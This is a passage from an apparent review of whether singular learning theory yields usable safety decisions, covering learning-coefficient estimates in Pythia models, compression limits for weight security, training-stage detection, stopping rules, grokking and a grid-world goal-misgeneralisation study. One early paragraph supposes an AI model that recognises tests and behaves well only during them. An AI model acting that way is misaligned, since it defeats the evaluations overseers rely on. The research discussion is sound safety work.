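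Even the stronger case shows only that developers need some theory, which might not be singular learning theory. The paper also calls for work in other mathematical and physical frameworks, and acknowledges that the understanding safety requires may be impossible to achieve. It discusses critics who would put the effort into guardrails and policy instead. A developer who cannot be confident that a model is aligned can still restrict what it may do, or decide not to release it.

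Proponents draw a historical argument from steam engines. In 1817, as Hoogland tells it, a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also saw a need for longer-term research into how engines behave at higher temperatures and pressures. Thermodynamics followed over the next few decades. Hoogland sees AI at a similar point, and compares guardrails to safety valves and tests of dangerous capabilities to pressure tests.

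In this story, however, the practical recommendations came decades before the theory. The story may show that engineers needed thermodynamics to keep building more powerful engines safely, but it doesn't show that they needed it before they could make engines safer. Nuclear power, which *You Are What You Eat* also mentions, is a better example for the proponents, because physicists understood chain reactions before they built a reactor.

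An engineer can test a boiler above its working pressure and trust the result, because iron responds to pressure the same way in a workshop and at sea. An AI model that can tell when it is being tested, however, might behave well only during tests. This difference is a better reason to want a theory than the history of steam engines, but a theory would help only if it could reveal what the tests miss.

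### What has followed from the promises

Proponents have produced research methods more readily than they have changed developers' decisions. The dates of the newer papers in the table come from the publication list on Developmental Interpretability, a research community's website. The account of current work comes from a Timaeus hiring notice with an April 2026 deadline.

| Promised use | Decision it would inform | When promised | Delivered |
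|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting stages | When to inspect or stop a run | July 2023 | Stages in small transformers (2024); changes in separate attention heads (2025) |
| Evaluations based on understanding | Whether to trust a good test score | October 2023, with a first project due in April 2025 | Not among the programmes Timaeus named in 2026 |
| Anomaly detection | Whether to act on a particular output | Early 2024, with no date | Not among the programmes Timaeus named in 2026 |
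| Control of training data | What to train on | February 2025 | A method with small-scale tests (January 2026); work on biases in reward models |
| Data attribution | Which examples to remove or reweight | September 2025 | A paper on tracing stages to training data (October 2025) |

Data attribution arrived first, within weeks of Hoogland's talk. It also depends least on the proponents' argument, because researchers can test an estimate of an example's influence by retraining the model without that example. The compression project led towards a decision about security, and Urdshals and colleagues published on the same question in 2025.

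Detecting stages in training has the longest record, and researchers have extended it to larger models. The introduction to *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Hoogland and Murfet, credits Timaeus with identifying such stages in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But Murfet says in the interview that nobody expects to see hundreds of clear steps in a large model's training, and that researchers will need more sensitive tools to find structure in a process that looks fairly uniform.

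The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, gives an example of what those instruments might do. While training Claude 4, Anthropic accidentally left out a safety dataset about harmful system prompts, which are instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation. The model followed such prompts when it should have refused. Anthropic found the problem by testing the model's behaviour, and fixed it. Labenz hopes measurements during training could catch such a mistake sooner, which would save time and computation. However, testing earlier checkpoints on harmful prompts might save as much and would require no new theory.

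Timaeus had hoped to show concrete safety improvements on frontier models within a year. In the 2026 launch statement of a new organisation, Resolution, Timaeus leaders Murfet and Hoogland and their co-founders wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

### Resolution and its portfolio

Researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute launched an organisation called Sequent in June 2026. Two weeks later, they renamed it Resolution because a startup was already using the first name, according to the organisation's *We’re changing our name*. The new name refers to both a method of logical proof and the resolution of singularities, the technique from algebraic geometry that underlies Watanabe's theory. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads the research.

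The new organisation is much more ambitious than Timaeus, which had grown to about 20 people by April 2026. Its founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and plan to automate much of the research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base sum, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is initially its only backer.

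This money supports alignment theory in general, so it is only weak evidence of how much the funder expects from singular learning theory. Resolution describes its work as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and hopes that success in any one would justify more confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent model. Resolution lists singular learning theory under learning theory, alongside computational mechanics and other theories of deep learning. Its other areas include game theory, the study of the personas that models adopt, and scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

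The newsletter Import AI (2026) highlighted the founders' criticism that most leading AI labs work reactively, using methods that work but give no principled insight into when they will fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving says the labs prefer experiments because experiments have a long record of success, and grants that the labs might be right. Irving hopes to advise them on which training algorithm to use. Researchers would show in a simplified setting that one algorithm fails and another works, and a lab would then try the better one at scale.

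The founders give singular learning theory a limited role in this. It might identify the "knobs" of training, such as when to intervene for the greatest effect on a model's behaviour, but it cannot show how to set them, because it does not determine what the behaviour should be. The founders look to scalable oversight for that. A developer who could choose data to produce any behaviour would still have to recognise good behaviour in a model too capable for people to supervise unaided.

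## Measuring large models: accuracy, cost and compression

The proponents' plans assume that researchers can measure the learning coefficient in models as large as those developers deploy. Researchers have now estimated it for language models with billions of parameters. A developer who wants to act on an estimate needs to know whether it is close to the true coefficient, or at least whether it rises and falls with something that matters.

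### How the settings change the answer

Researchers usually run the SGLD sampler as several independent chains, each a hundred or more steps long. The estimate is the loss's average rise above its starting value across these steps, multiplied by $n\beta$.

That multiplier, the inverse temperature, also sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how hard it pulls the weights back towards their trained values. In theory these two settings should hardly affect the answer, but in practice they do. Ji and colleagues give a formula that shows why, for a loss shaped exactly like a quadratic bowl. If $\mu_i$ is the curvature of the bowl in direction $i$, a sampler that runs for long enough gives

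$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \gamma/(n\beta)}$$

A direction adds almost 1/2 to the estimated coefficient if its curvature is far above the threshold $\gamma/(n\beta)$, and almost nothing if far below. Suppose a model has three directions, with curvatures 10, 0.1 and 0.001. The data constrain all three, so the true coefficient is 1.5.

| Threshold | From curvature 10 | From curvature 0.1 | From curvature 0.001 | Estimate |
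|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.45 |

With three directions, a researcher can lower the threshold until the estimate stops rising. When Ji and colleagues tried this on the components of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, the estimate kept rising because the curvatures decrease to tiny values without a gap. Each tenfold cut in the threshold raised the estimate about fourfold, and the last cuts raised it by even more.

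The step size matters because chains are short. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square root of the step size $\eta$, so after $s$ steps a weight has typically drifted by about $\sqrt{\eta s}$ unless the pull is strong. With $\eta = 0.000025$ and 160 steps, the drift is 0.063, more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. If the step size is too small, the sampler barely explores before it stops.

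Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The only inverse temperature with a theoretical justification, $\beta = 1/\log n$, did not give them stable estimates, so they fixed $n\beta$ at 30. Their estimates were in the hundreds whether a model had millions or billions of parameters, which they call unrealistic. The theorems that guarantee SGLD's accuracy require conditions such as long chains and shrinking step sizes, but the chains in this study ran for only 100 or 200 steps. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under the same settings, and assume that the errors stay similar throughout training. A developer who accepts that assumption can follow a trend, but has no basis for a rule such as "stop the run if the coefficient passes 500".

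### A test on bracket matching

Nobody can check these estimates against true values for language models, because those values are unknown. Even for networks with one hidden layer, Kurumadani's upper bounds can be too high when there is more than one input, though they match the known values when there is only one. Ji and colleagues instead compared the geometry around each component of Pythia-1B with how much that component contributes to a task.

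The task uses strings of four kinds of nested brackets, and the model has to predict the next closing bracket. A simple algorithm solves it by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so the researchers knew every quantity a network might need to compute. Pythia-1B ranks the correct closing bracket first 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. When only the four closing brackets are considered, it picks the right one 86% of the time.

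The researchers first worked out, without using any geometry, how the network does this. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (blocks that process each position in the text separately). By removing components, restoring them and tracing their effects, they identified a circuit of 26 of these 144 components. Its five stages encode each bracket, update the stack, read off which kind of bracket is needed, turn that into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. When they deleted the circuit's record of the stack, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random information of the same size left accuracy at around 60%.

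They then tested the sampler on five components and on the whole model, each at four checkpoints. With the standard software's settings, it moved the weights by about three times their typical size, or nearly seven times with a larger step size. No chain ended at weights where the model still made roughly the same predictions. Under every standard setting they tried, the loss fell in at least 21 of the 24 cases, because the sampler was in effect fine-tuning the model on the test batch. The estimate was then negative, which a learning coefficient cannot be.

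Sampling failed differently with a much weaker pull and less weight on the loss. The whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 it would score by guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary. The sampler had destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Keeping the weights close requires a pull about 7,000 times the standard one. The pull and the noise then outweigh the loss, so the sampler measures only how random noise affects the model.

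Ji and colleagues therefore set the boundary themselves. They drew random displacements around the trained weights and kept only those that barely changed the model's predictions, with accuracy changing by at most two percentage points. They measured the curvature of all 144 components at all 154 published checkpoints, and looked beyond curvature in more detail on 33 of them.

Inside this region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. Higher-order terms typically contributed about 0.03% at the strongest setting checked. This curvature is the Fisher information, a long-established measure of how quickly a model's predictions change as its weights move. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by the sampled estimate gave almost the same order as ranking them by total Fisher information, with a correlation of 0.997.

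This does not refute the theory, because the coefficient describes the limit of ever smaller errors, which no practical measurement reaches. But proponents have often presented the coefficient as an improvement on curvature, because it handles directions in which the loss is flatter than a parabola. In the one large model where researchers have separated the coefficient from curvature, a developer could have learned the same thing from the Fisher information, which measures curvature.

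### What the measurements track

The researchers tested each component's importance by ablation, setting its output to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. On the bracket strings, the estimate ranked components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64 across all components, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads. On natural text containing brackets, the overall correlation dropped to 0.16, and the correlation among the heads was slightly negative.

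The natural text had only 177 places to score, compared with 5,493 in the bracket strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for it. The result also depends on the units used to displace the weights. Those correlations come from displacing each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights around it. When the researchers displaced every weight by the same absolute amount, which also changed the overall size of the disturbance, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true coefficient would not change with the units, so the theory gives no basis for choosing which ones to use for an estimate. A developer could choose them only by comparing the results with ablation, which would mean running the ablations anyway.

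Even the exact coefficient need not match a component's importance. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model whose average output is one weight multiplied by a fixed strength $s$. The coefficient counts constraints, and the data determine this one weight for any $s$ above zero, so the coefficient is always 1/2. But setting the weight to zero changes the predictions by $s^2/2$, which can be negligible or enormous depending on $s$.

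An alarm based on curvature would also have to go off at the right time. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers paired each component's curvature with the ablation effect of the median component instead of its own. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model, so the alarm would do little to identify which component had changed.

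A more direct measurement tracked the ablation effect much better. The researchers turned each component's output up and down by a fraction of a percent and recorded how sharply the predictions changed. Changes in this sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. This is unsurprising because turning an output down slightly is a small ablation. But once the researchers accounted for this sensitivity, total curvature added almost no information about the ablation effect.

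Redundant components are also hard to measure. At step 32,000 of training, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, measured as a difference in logits (the scores from which the model computes probabilities). The effects of removing the heads one at a time added up to only 0.08, because the remaining heads could compensate. Changes in the heads' summed curvature tracked the sum of the separate removals but not the effect of removing all the heads together. A developer who measured components individually could therefore overlook an ability that several of them share.

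Agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.16 when the test moved from artificial brackets to brackets in ordinary text. This is the most worrying result for using the measurement as an alarm, because developers would want to apply it to behaviour whose mechanism nobody knows, which is a much bigger change.

Ji and colleagues still see a use for these methods, which could help interpretability researchers decide where to look. Researchers now build circuits by hand, for one task and checkpoint at a time, and their results depend on what they put in place of a removed output. Geometric measurements need no such replacement, and a program can repeat them for every component throughout training.

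During training, Pythia-1B gradually comes to represent how far back the last open bracket is. The output of the sampler that strayed too far rose along with this ability, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. No measurement confined to the well-behaved region did the same. Between neighbouring checkpoints, though, the correlation was only 0.02, so a developer could not have used the output to tell when the ability was forming.

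These results all come from one model and essentially one task. Ji and colleagues did not test the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, which include a different version of the sampler, so the chains run with those settings may have behaved better.

### Predicting how far a model will compress

Compression gives the estimates a more practical test. Developers often shrink a trained model by quantising it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small number of allowed values. A model with slack in its weights should tolerate coarser rounding. Urdshals and colleagues turn this intuition into a formula for the number of bits $b$ needed per weight, in a model with $d$ weights, to keep the increase in loss below $\epsilon$:

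$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

They derive it by comparing two volumes. Rounding confines the weights to a small cell, and the derivation requires this cell's volume to be no larger than the volume of good settings. They acknowledge that this argument is less formal than their theorem about code lengths. It can fail for simple rounding, as the loss $(u+v)^2$ from the first section shows with a tolerance of 0.0001. The good settings form a strip about 0.01 wide and, say, 1 long, so it has about the same area as a square cell with sides of 0.1. But rounding $u$ and $v$ separately to a grid with that spacing can change their sum by 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A better compression method could choose grid points that lie along the strip. The coefficient is thus more relevant to the best possible compression than to ordinary rounding.

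The researchers took checkpoints of Pythia models from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training seemed unstable. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of values needed with the estimated coefficient. They also tried other ways of compressing or disturbing the models.

| Method | Result as the estimated coefficient rises |
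|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values tuned to limit the damage | More values needed; close to a straight line over selected checkpoints ($R^2$ of at least 0.98) |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | More values needed, but a poorer straight line |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly less compressible; levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
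| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly less tolerant of noise |
| Adding equal noise to every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining briefly | Results too irregular to compare |

The straight lines are weaker evidence for the estimates than an $R^2$ of 0.98 suggests. In most of the models, the estimated coefficient and the number of values needed both rise smoothly during training. Urdshals and colleagues regard the lines as an independent check that their estimates measure something real, but when they plotted the number of values against the training step instead, the curves looked much the same. A developer could therefore have predicted compressibility about as well from the step count, which requires no estimation. A more demanding test would compare models trained for equally long but with different coefficients.

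Both measurements also depend on how much the loss rises when the weights change, whether through rounding or through the estimator. Some correlation would therefore be likely even if the estimate were far from the true coefficient. This similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because adding equal noise to every weight also changes the weights, and it gave no simple pattern.

The formula also fails to predict the size of a compressed model. With a coefficient of 500 and the experiment's tolerance of 0.5, it gives a total of 500 bits for all the weights, about enough to store 60 characters of text. Either the estimates are far too low, or the terms that the formula leaves out account for almost all of the size. The formula is meant for very small tolerances, but a tolerance of 0.5 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 40% on average. The researchers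 found similar curves at other tolerances, but they used them to compare checkpoints, not to predict file sizes.

### Compressing the model instead

A developer who wants to know whether a model will still work well after its weights are rounded to 4 bits can round them and test the model. This tests the actual compression method, and the developer can check whatever matters, including whether the compressed model still refuses harmful requests, which a coefficient computed from the average loss on internet text would not show.

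Testing compressed versions also takes little compute. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU, for one estimate on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so covering 154 checkpoints would take about 540 hours. They used four chains of 100 steps for each estimate, with 32 passages of text per step. Measuring the loss of one compressed version on the eight batches they used for the starting loss would take a fiftieth as much text and no gradients. A developer could try dozens of compressed versions with less compute than a single estimate requires.

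Direct compression can replace the coefficient as a measure of complexity. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures the complexity of networks by compressing them throughout training, and reports that it rises as they memorise and falls as they generalise. This approach needs no posterior or sampler, but its results depend on the quality of the compression method.

Most decisions about compression are commercial. Urdshals and colleagues note that Meta roughly halved the memory its Llama models use by quantising them, and that halving a model's memory use can double its operational value. For safety, the relevant decision is how to protect a model's weights from theft. If a thief can compress a model to a tenth of its size, limits on how much data may leave a data centre give a tenth of the protection. Ordinary tests show only that a thief could shrink the model at least as far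 as today's methods allow, but a defender wants to know how far any method could ever shrink it.

A theory could in principle provide that limit, and this is the best argument for using the coefficient here. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code of a certain length exists, but they do not rule out a shorter one, so their theorem does not provide the limit. The theorem also concerns the length of a message describing a dataset, which they connect to the size of a stored model only through the looser argument about volumes.

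A thief might not need the whole model either. Much of a language model's capacity goes to memorised text, and a thief who wanted only one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, could discard most of that text. A limit based on the loss over all internet text would then overstate how much data the thief has to move. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that later work could bound the information needed to transmit one capability. Their framework does not yet cover capabilities gained from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining.

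## Using the learning coefficient to decide when to stop or inspect a training run

Compression is applied after training, but a developer deciding when to stop or inspect a run needs measurements during training. It is enough for these measurements to change when the network does.

### From a curve to a decision

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, developed a way to divide a training run into stages. Adding the actions that proponents have suggested gives a complete procedure:

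1. Save checkpoints throughout the run.
2. Estimate the learning coefficient at each checkpoint, with the same sampler settings every time.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates and calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, or comes close to zero and then moves away again.
5. At each boundary, stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint, or run extra tests before going on.

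The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithmic time scale and the tolerance for "close to zero". Once a researcher fixes these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

The program can recognise a plateau only after the curve has left it, so the developer always learns of a boundary late. On a logarithmic scale, the delay in steps grows as the run gets longer. If confirming a boundary takes 10% more training, the developer would learn of a boundary at step 10,000 after another 1,000 steps, and of one at step 1,000,000 after another 100,000.

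How early the learning coefficient must signal a change depends on what the developer wants to do. A developer looking for the best checkpoint can let the run finish and go back, wasting some computation, but one trying to prevent a dangerous ability needs a signal before the ability forms. In both cases, the coefficient has to provide information that the loss and ordinary tests don't, and each false alarm leads to an unnecessary pause or round of testing.

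### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and their co-authors tried the first four steps on two small transformers. For one of them, the 3-million-parameter language model mentioned earlier, the procedure divided training into five stages. The researchers then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure that coincided with these stages.

| Training steps | What the language model learned |
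|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which tokens tend to follow each single token |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and how to use a token's position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same continuation will follow |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

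Induction heads help a model with in-context learning, the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This ability improved in the fourth stage, after the boundary at step 6,500, but a developer could not have known from that boundary which ability would improve. The researchers found an earlier sign by measuring how strongly the heads read one another's output. The heads that would later perform this task had begun to work together before step 6,500, when neither the model's predictions nor its attention patterns had measurably changed. To look for that sign, though, a developer would have to know which mechanism to expect.

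The main argument for using the learning coefficient is that, as Hoogland and colleagues point out, it can reveal a change in a model without anyone understanding the mechanism beforehand, although someone still has to work out what changed. Timaeus hoped in early 2024 that such methods, combined with an analysis of how a model's outputs change during training, could bring out a model's capabilities automatically. Evaluators would then depend less on tests for capabilities they had already thought of.

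The experiment does not show how often a boundary would be a false alarm. The researchers searched for changes near the boundaries but did not report how many changes the same search would have found around randomly chosen steps. They repeated the training with five random seeds and found the first four stages each time. In three of the five runs, the procedure also split the last stage, but they drew no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy late in training. This noise is a problem for developers, who usually deploy a model from the end of a run.

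The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve regression problems in context. After step 40,000, its learning coefficient began to fall. The model kept improving on typical problems but became worse at problems with unusually large inputs. A developer who cared about such inputs might have preferred the checkpoint from step 40,000.

The loss curve also clearly showed that boundary and the one at step 1,000, but not the later ones. Two standard measures of curvature did not detect three of the four boundaries, so here, unlike in the tests on Pythia-1B, the coefficient provided information that they did not. But a direct test with large inputs shows the loss of robustness as it happens, and the developer can also see from it what has gone wrong.

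The researchers estimated the coefficient from saved checkpoints and did not use it to stop or alter either run. Estimating it throughout the language model's training took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU. For the repeated runs, they used fewer sampling chains, which cut the estimation time to about two hours per run on Google's TPU chips.

### Stopping before a general solution disappears

Stopping at the right time matters most when a network learns something useful and later loses it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs. A hidden task, made up of eight numbers, determines how the inputs produce the outputs, apart from random noise. The transformer has to predict each output from the pairs before it.

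The researchers chose a fixed set of $M$ tasks for each model and drew every training sequence from that set. A model can then succeed by estimating the hidden task from the pairs alone with ridge regression, a standard method that also works for tasks the model has never seen. It can also succeed by memorising the $M$ training tasks and working out which fits the pairs best. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks for any finite $M$, but a higher loss on new ones.

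Carroll and his co-authors trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps. Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it towards the memorised solution. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. Models trained on 362 tasks or more came close to ridge regression and stayed there.

For a developer who wants the general solution, the best stopping step is

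$$t_M = \arg\min_t \; \ell_{\text{new}}(w_t)$$

where $\ell_{\text{new}}(w_t)$ is the loss on new tasks at step $t$. The researchers found these steps:

| Training tasks ($M$) | Best stopping step | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 2% |
| 46 | 3,300 | 2% |
| 64 | 9,200 | 6% |
| 128 | 14,700 | 10% |
| 256 | 29,700 | 20% |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | 97% |

A developer could not safely carry a stopping step over from one dataset to another. Going from 46 tasks to 64 almost triples it.

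The order of events fits the theory, because ridge regression has the higher training loss but, in these cases, the lower coefficient. When Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout training, it rose sharply near the best stopping step for some of the smaller values of $M$ in this range. A developer who saw the rise could have gone back to the checkpoint just before it. For larger $M$, the rise was weaker or missing. The coefficient of every model also fell late in training, which may have hidden the rise.

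Relying on the theory would also have led to a false alarm. It implies that models should always switch to the memorised solution eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including too little training and too small a network, but do not settle on one.

To use the spike as a stopping rule, a developer would have to know in advance that the network would find a general solution first, that this solution was the one to keep, and that a spike would mean the network was losing it. Otherwise the developer might mistake the spike for progress, because training loss keeps falling as the network memorises.

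Testing on held-out tasks would give exactly the right stopping time, because the researchers used that test to define the right time. It also takes far less compute. Their test used 512 sequences, while each coefficient estimate used about 33 million (eight chains of 4,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step). That is 64,000 times as many as the test, and about a fifth of the number used in the model's entire training.

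The coefficient would be more valuable to a developer who had no held-out tasks, perhaps because nobody had anticipated the kind of input on which the model would later fail. But Carroll and colleagues also found a sign of the switch that requires neither new tasks nor a sampler. They recorded every checkpoint's predictions on sequences from one training task shared by all the models, and used principal component analysis to find the main ways the predictions varied. The second component changed direction at about the best stopping step.

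This method can also produce turning points from a purely random walk, so the researchers trusted the ones they found only because they agreed with the loss on new tasks. They also analysed all the models together after training, which a developer with a single unfinished run could not do.

### Waiting for a network to generalise

With grokking, the developer instead has to decide whether more training is worth paying for when a network has memorised its training examples but fails on new ones. The network's performance on held-out examples may not show whether it is about to generalise.

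Cullen and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds and estimated the learning coefficient from the training data alone. On average, the coefficient peaked and began to fall before accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during this time. This is the clearest case of the coefficient changing before behaviour did, and a developer who saw the peak might have decided to continue training.

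The researchers also tracked the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. It takes less compute to measure than the coefficient and gave the same warning. It followed the coefficient closely until grokking was over, and peaked before the networks generalised. After grokking, the coefficient kept falling while the trace rose, but by then the developer would no longer have needed a warning.

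A developer also cannot tell from the average over 100 runs how reliable the peak is in a single run, or how often the coefficient peaks without grokking afterwards. No fixed value of the coefficient shows that a network has generalised. In these experiments, networks of every width generalised, but their final coefficients grew in proportion to the number of hidden units.

Developers cannot yet use formulas for the learning coefficient to set a threshold for stopping. Cullen and colleagues derive one formula for the memorising solution and another for the late, generalising one. With 53 possible sums and 1,024 hidden units, the first gives at most 27,136 and the second gives 80,896. These values are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the network's first layer of weights as frozen. Comparing them anyway would make the generalising solution seem more complex, whereas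 the researchers argue that it is simpler. The second value is also only a reference point, and a trained network's coefficient could be well below it if the network effectively uses fewer hidden units.

A more direct test would be to predict when a network will grok. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) hypothesized that the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the change in its free energy, much as the speed of a chemical reaction depends on an energy. Of 500 networks trained on the same addition problem, 168 grokked. Among those, the relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation in timing.

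Even a good fit would not have given a developer a forecast, because Lakkapragada calculated the change in free energy from measurements before and after grokking. The analysis also left out the 332 networks that did not grok, which are the ones a developer would most want to identify early. A second experiment, with 60 of the small networks known as toy models of superposition, was inconclusive. The fitted line sloped up or down depending on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, so results of this kind can depend heavily on how a stage is defined.

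### Stopping too early in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions, and its way of choosing actions is called its policy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to this setting. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible average. The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds if actions always have the same results, but often fails if results depend partly on chance.

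They tested the theory with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The mouse earned more for reaching it quickly. Most runs passed through three policies:

- At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
- It then headed for the top-left corner and picked up the cheese if it could do so on the way.
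- Finally it went straight to the cheese.

Across 25 runs, the estimated coefficients for these policies averaged 28, 126 and 329. The estimate rose quickly at each change of policy, just as regret fell, so it gave no early warning of the change in behaviour.

Elliott and colleagues argue that the middle policy matters for alignment. If a developer had stopped the run they present in detail at step 2,000, the mouse would have sought the corner, although the developer presumably wanted it to seek cheese. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. The free energy formula offers an explanation, because a simpler policy with the wrong goal can have lower free energy when there are few episodes.

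This is a good reason to worry about stopping too early, but the developer could not have known from the coefficient to continue. It stayed at around 126 during the second phase, with no sign that a policy with a coefficient of 329 would follow. Moving the cheese and watching the mouse would have exposed the problem at once. The researchers could calculate the regret exactly because the grid has only 14,520 possible starting positions, whereas each coefficient estimate used 144 million simulated episodes.

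They could also estimate the time of the first change of policy without using the coefficient. If $\alpha$ is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each extra step reduces the reward, then the number of training steps from the first policy to the second was close to

$$-180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

For the main experiment, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, this gives about 990 steps. The formula was within 9.1% for every run that made this change. The researchers fitted it to those same runs, so it has not yet been tested as a forecast, but a developer would know both inputs before training began.

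The coefficient also drifted downwards during the last phase of every run, while the policy stayed almost the same. The drift may reflect a real simplification inside the network, but a developer looking for changes in behaviour would have found almost none.

### Acting on a boundary

Even with better timing, a developer who sees the learning coefficient change would still have to decide whether to stop before the change or train past it, and these experiments together show that the direction of the change is not enough to decide.

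| Experiment | Change in the coefficient | What happened to behaviour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with unlimited tasks (Hoogland and colleagues) | Fell | Worse on unusually large inputs | Stop before the change |
| Regression with few tasks (Carroll and colleagues) | Rose in some runs | Worse on new tasks | Stop before the change |
| Modular addition (Cullen and colleagues) | Fell | Generalised to new sums | Train past the change |
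| Mouse and cheese (Elliott and colleagues) | Rose | Pursued the intended goal | Train past the change |

Either a rise or a fall in the learning coefficient can accompany the intended behaviour or its loss. An automatic rule such as "stop when the coefficient rises" would have kept the general solution in some of Carroll's runs but left Elliott's mouse heading for the corner. To choose correctly, the developer needs to know how behaviour is changing, either from a behavioural test or from an understanding of the mechanism.

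Using boundaries only to schedule inspections avoids this problem, because the developer then decides what to do based on what the inspection finds. This could be worthwhile if inspections take so much work, such as weeks of experts' time, that the developer can inspect only a few checkpoints. None of these four studies compares this approach with inspecting the same number of checkpoints at regular intervals, so they do not show that inspecting at boundaries would find problems any sooner.

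All four also train small networks from scratch. A developer would often want a warning during fine-tuning or safety training, when the model already has most of its abilities and a harmful change might involve only a small part of the network. Elliott and colleagues suggest applying their methods to the reinforcement learning of large language models, but their experiments use only the grid.

Developers also have to choose between checkpoints from different runs, and the coefficient can be useful there without giving a warning. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2024) uses free energy to predict which pretrained model will adapt best to a new task. Munn and Wei pretrained image classifiers on 64 classes with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings, then fine-tuned them on 20 other classes. Models with lower free energy,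 estimated from the pretraining data alone, were more accurate after fine-tuning.

| Measure of the pretrained model | Correlation with accuracy after full fine-tuning | Correlation with accuracy after five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Of the two rival measures, geometric complexity describes how much a network's function varies, and the other describes how tightly its internal representations of each class cluster. Free energy did only slightly better than geometric complexity when fine-tuning data was plentiful, but much better with only five examples per class. Pretraining loss helped little because many of the models reached nearly the same value.

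This comes closer to a usable decision rule than any of the stopping experiments, since a developer could rank the candidates and fine-tune the best one. It would be most useful to a developer who does not yet know what the model will be used for. Munn and Wei acknowledge that free energy remains hard to compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They also did not compare this ranking with the obvious alternative of fine-tuning each candidate on a spare task and seeing which does best. They could have used the 16 classes left over in their dataset for this.

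## Choosing training data to control what a model learns: the method and its small-scale tests

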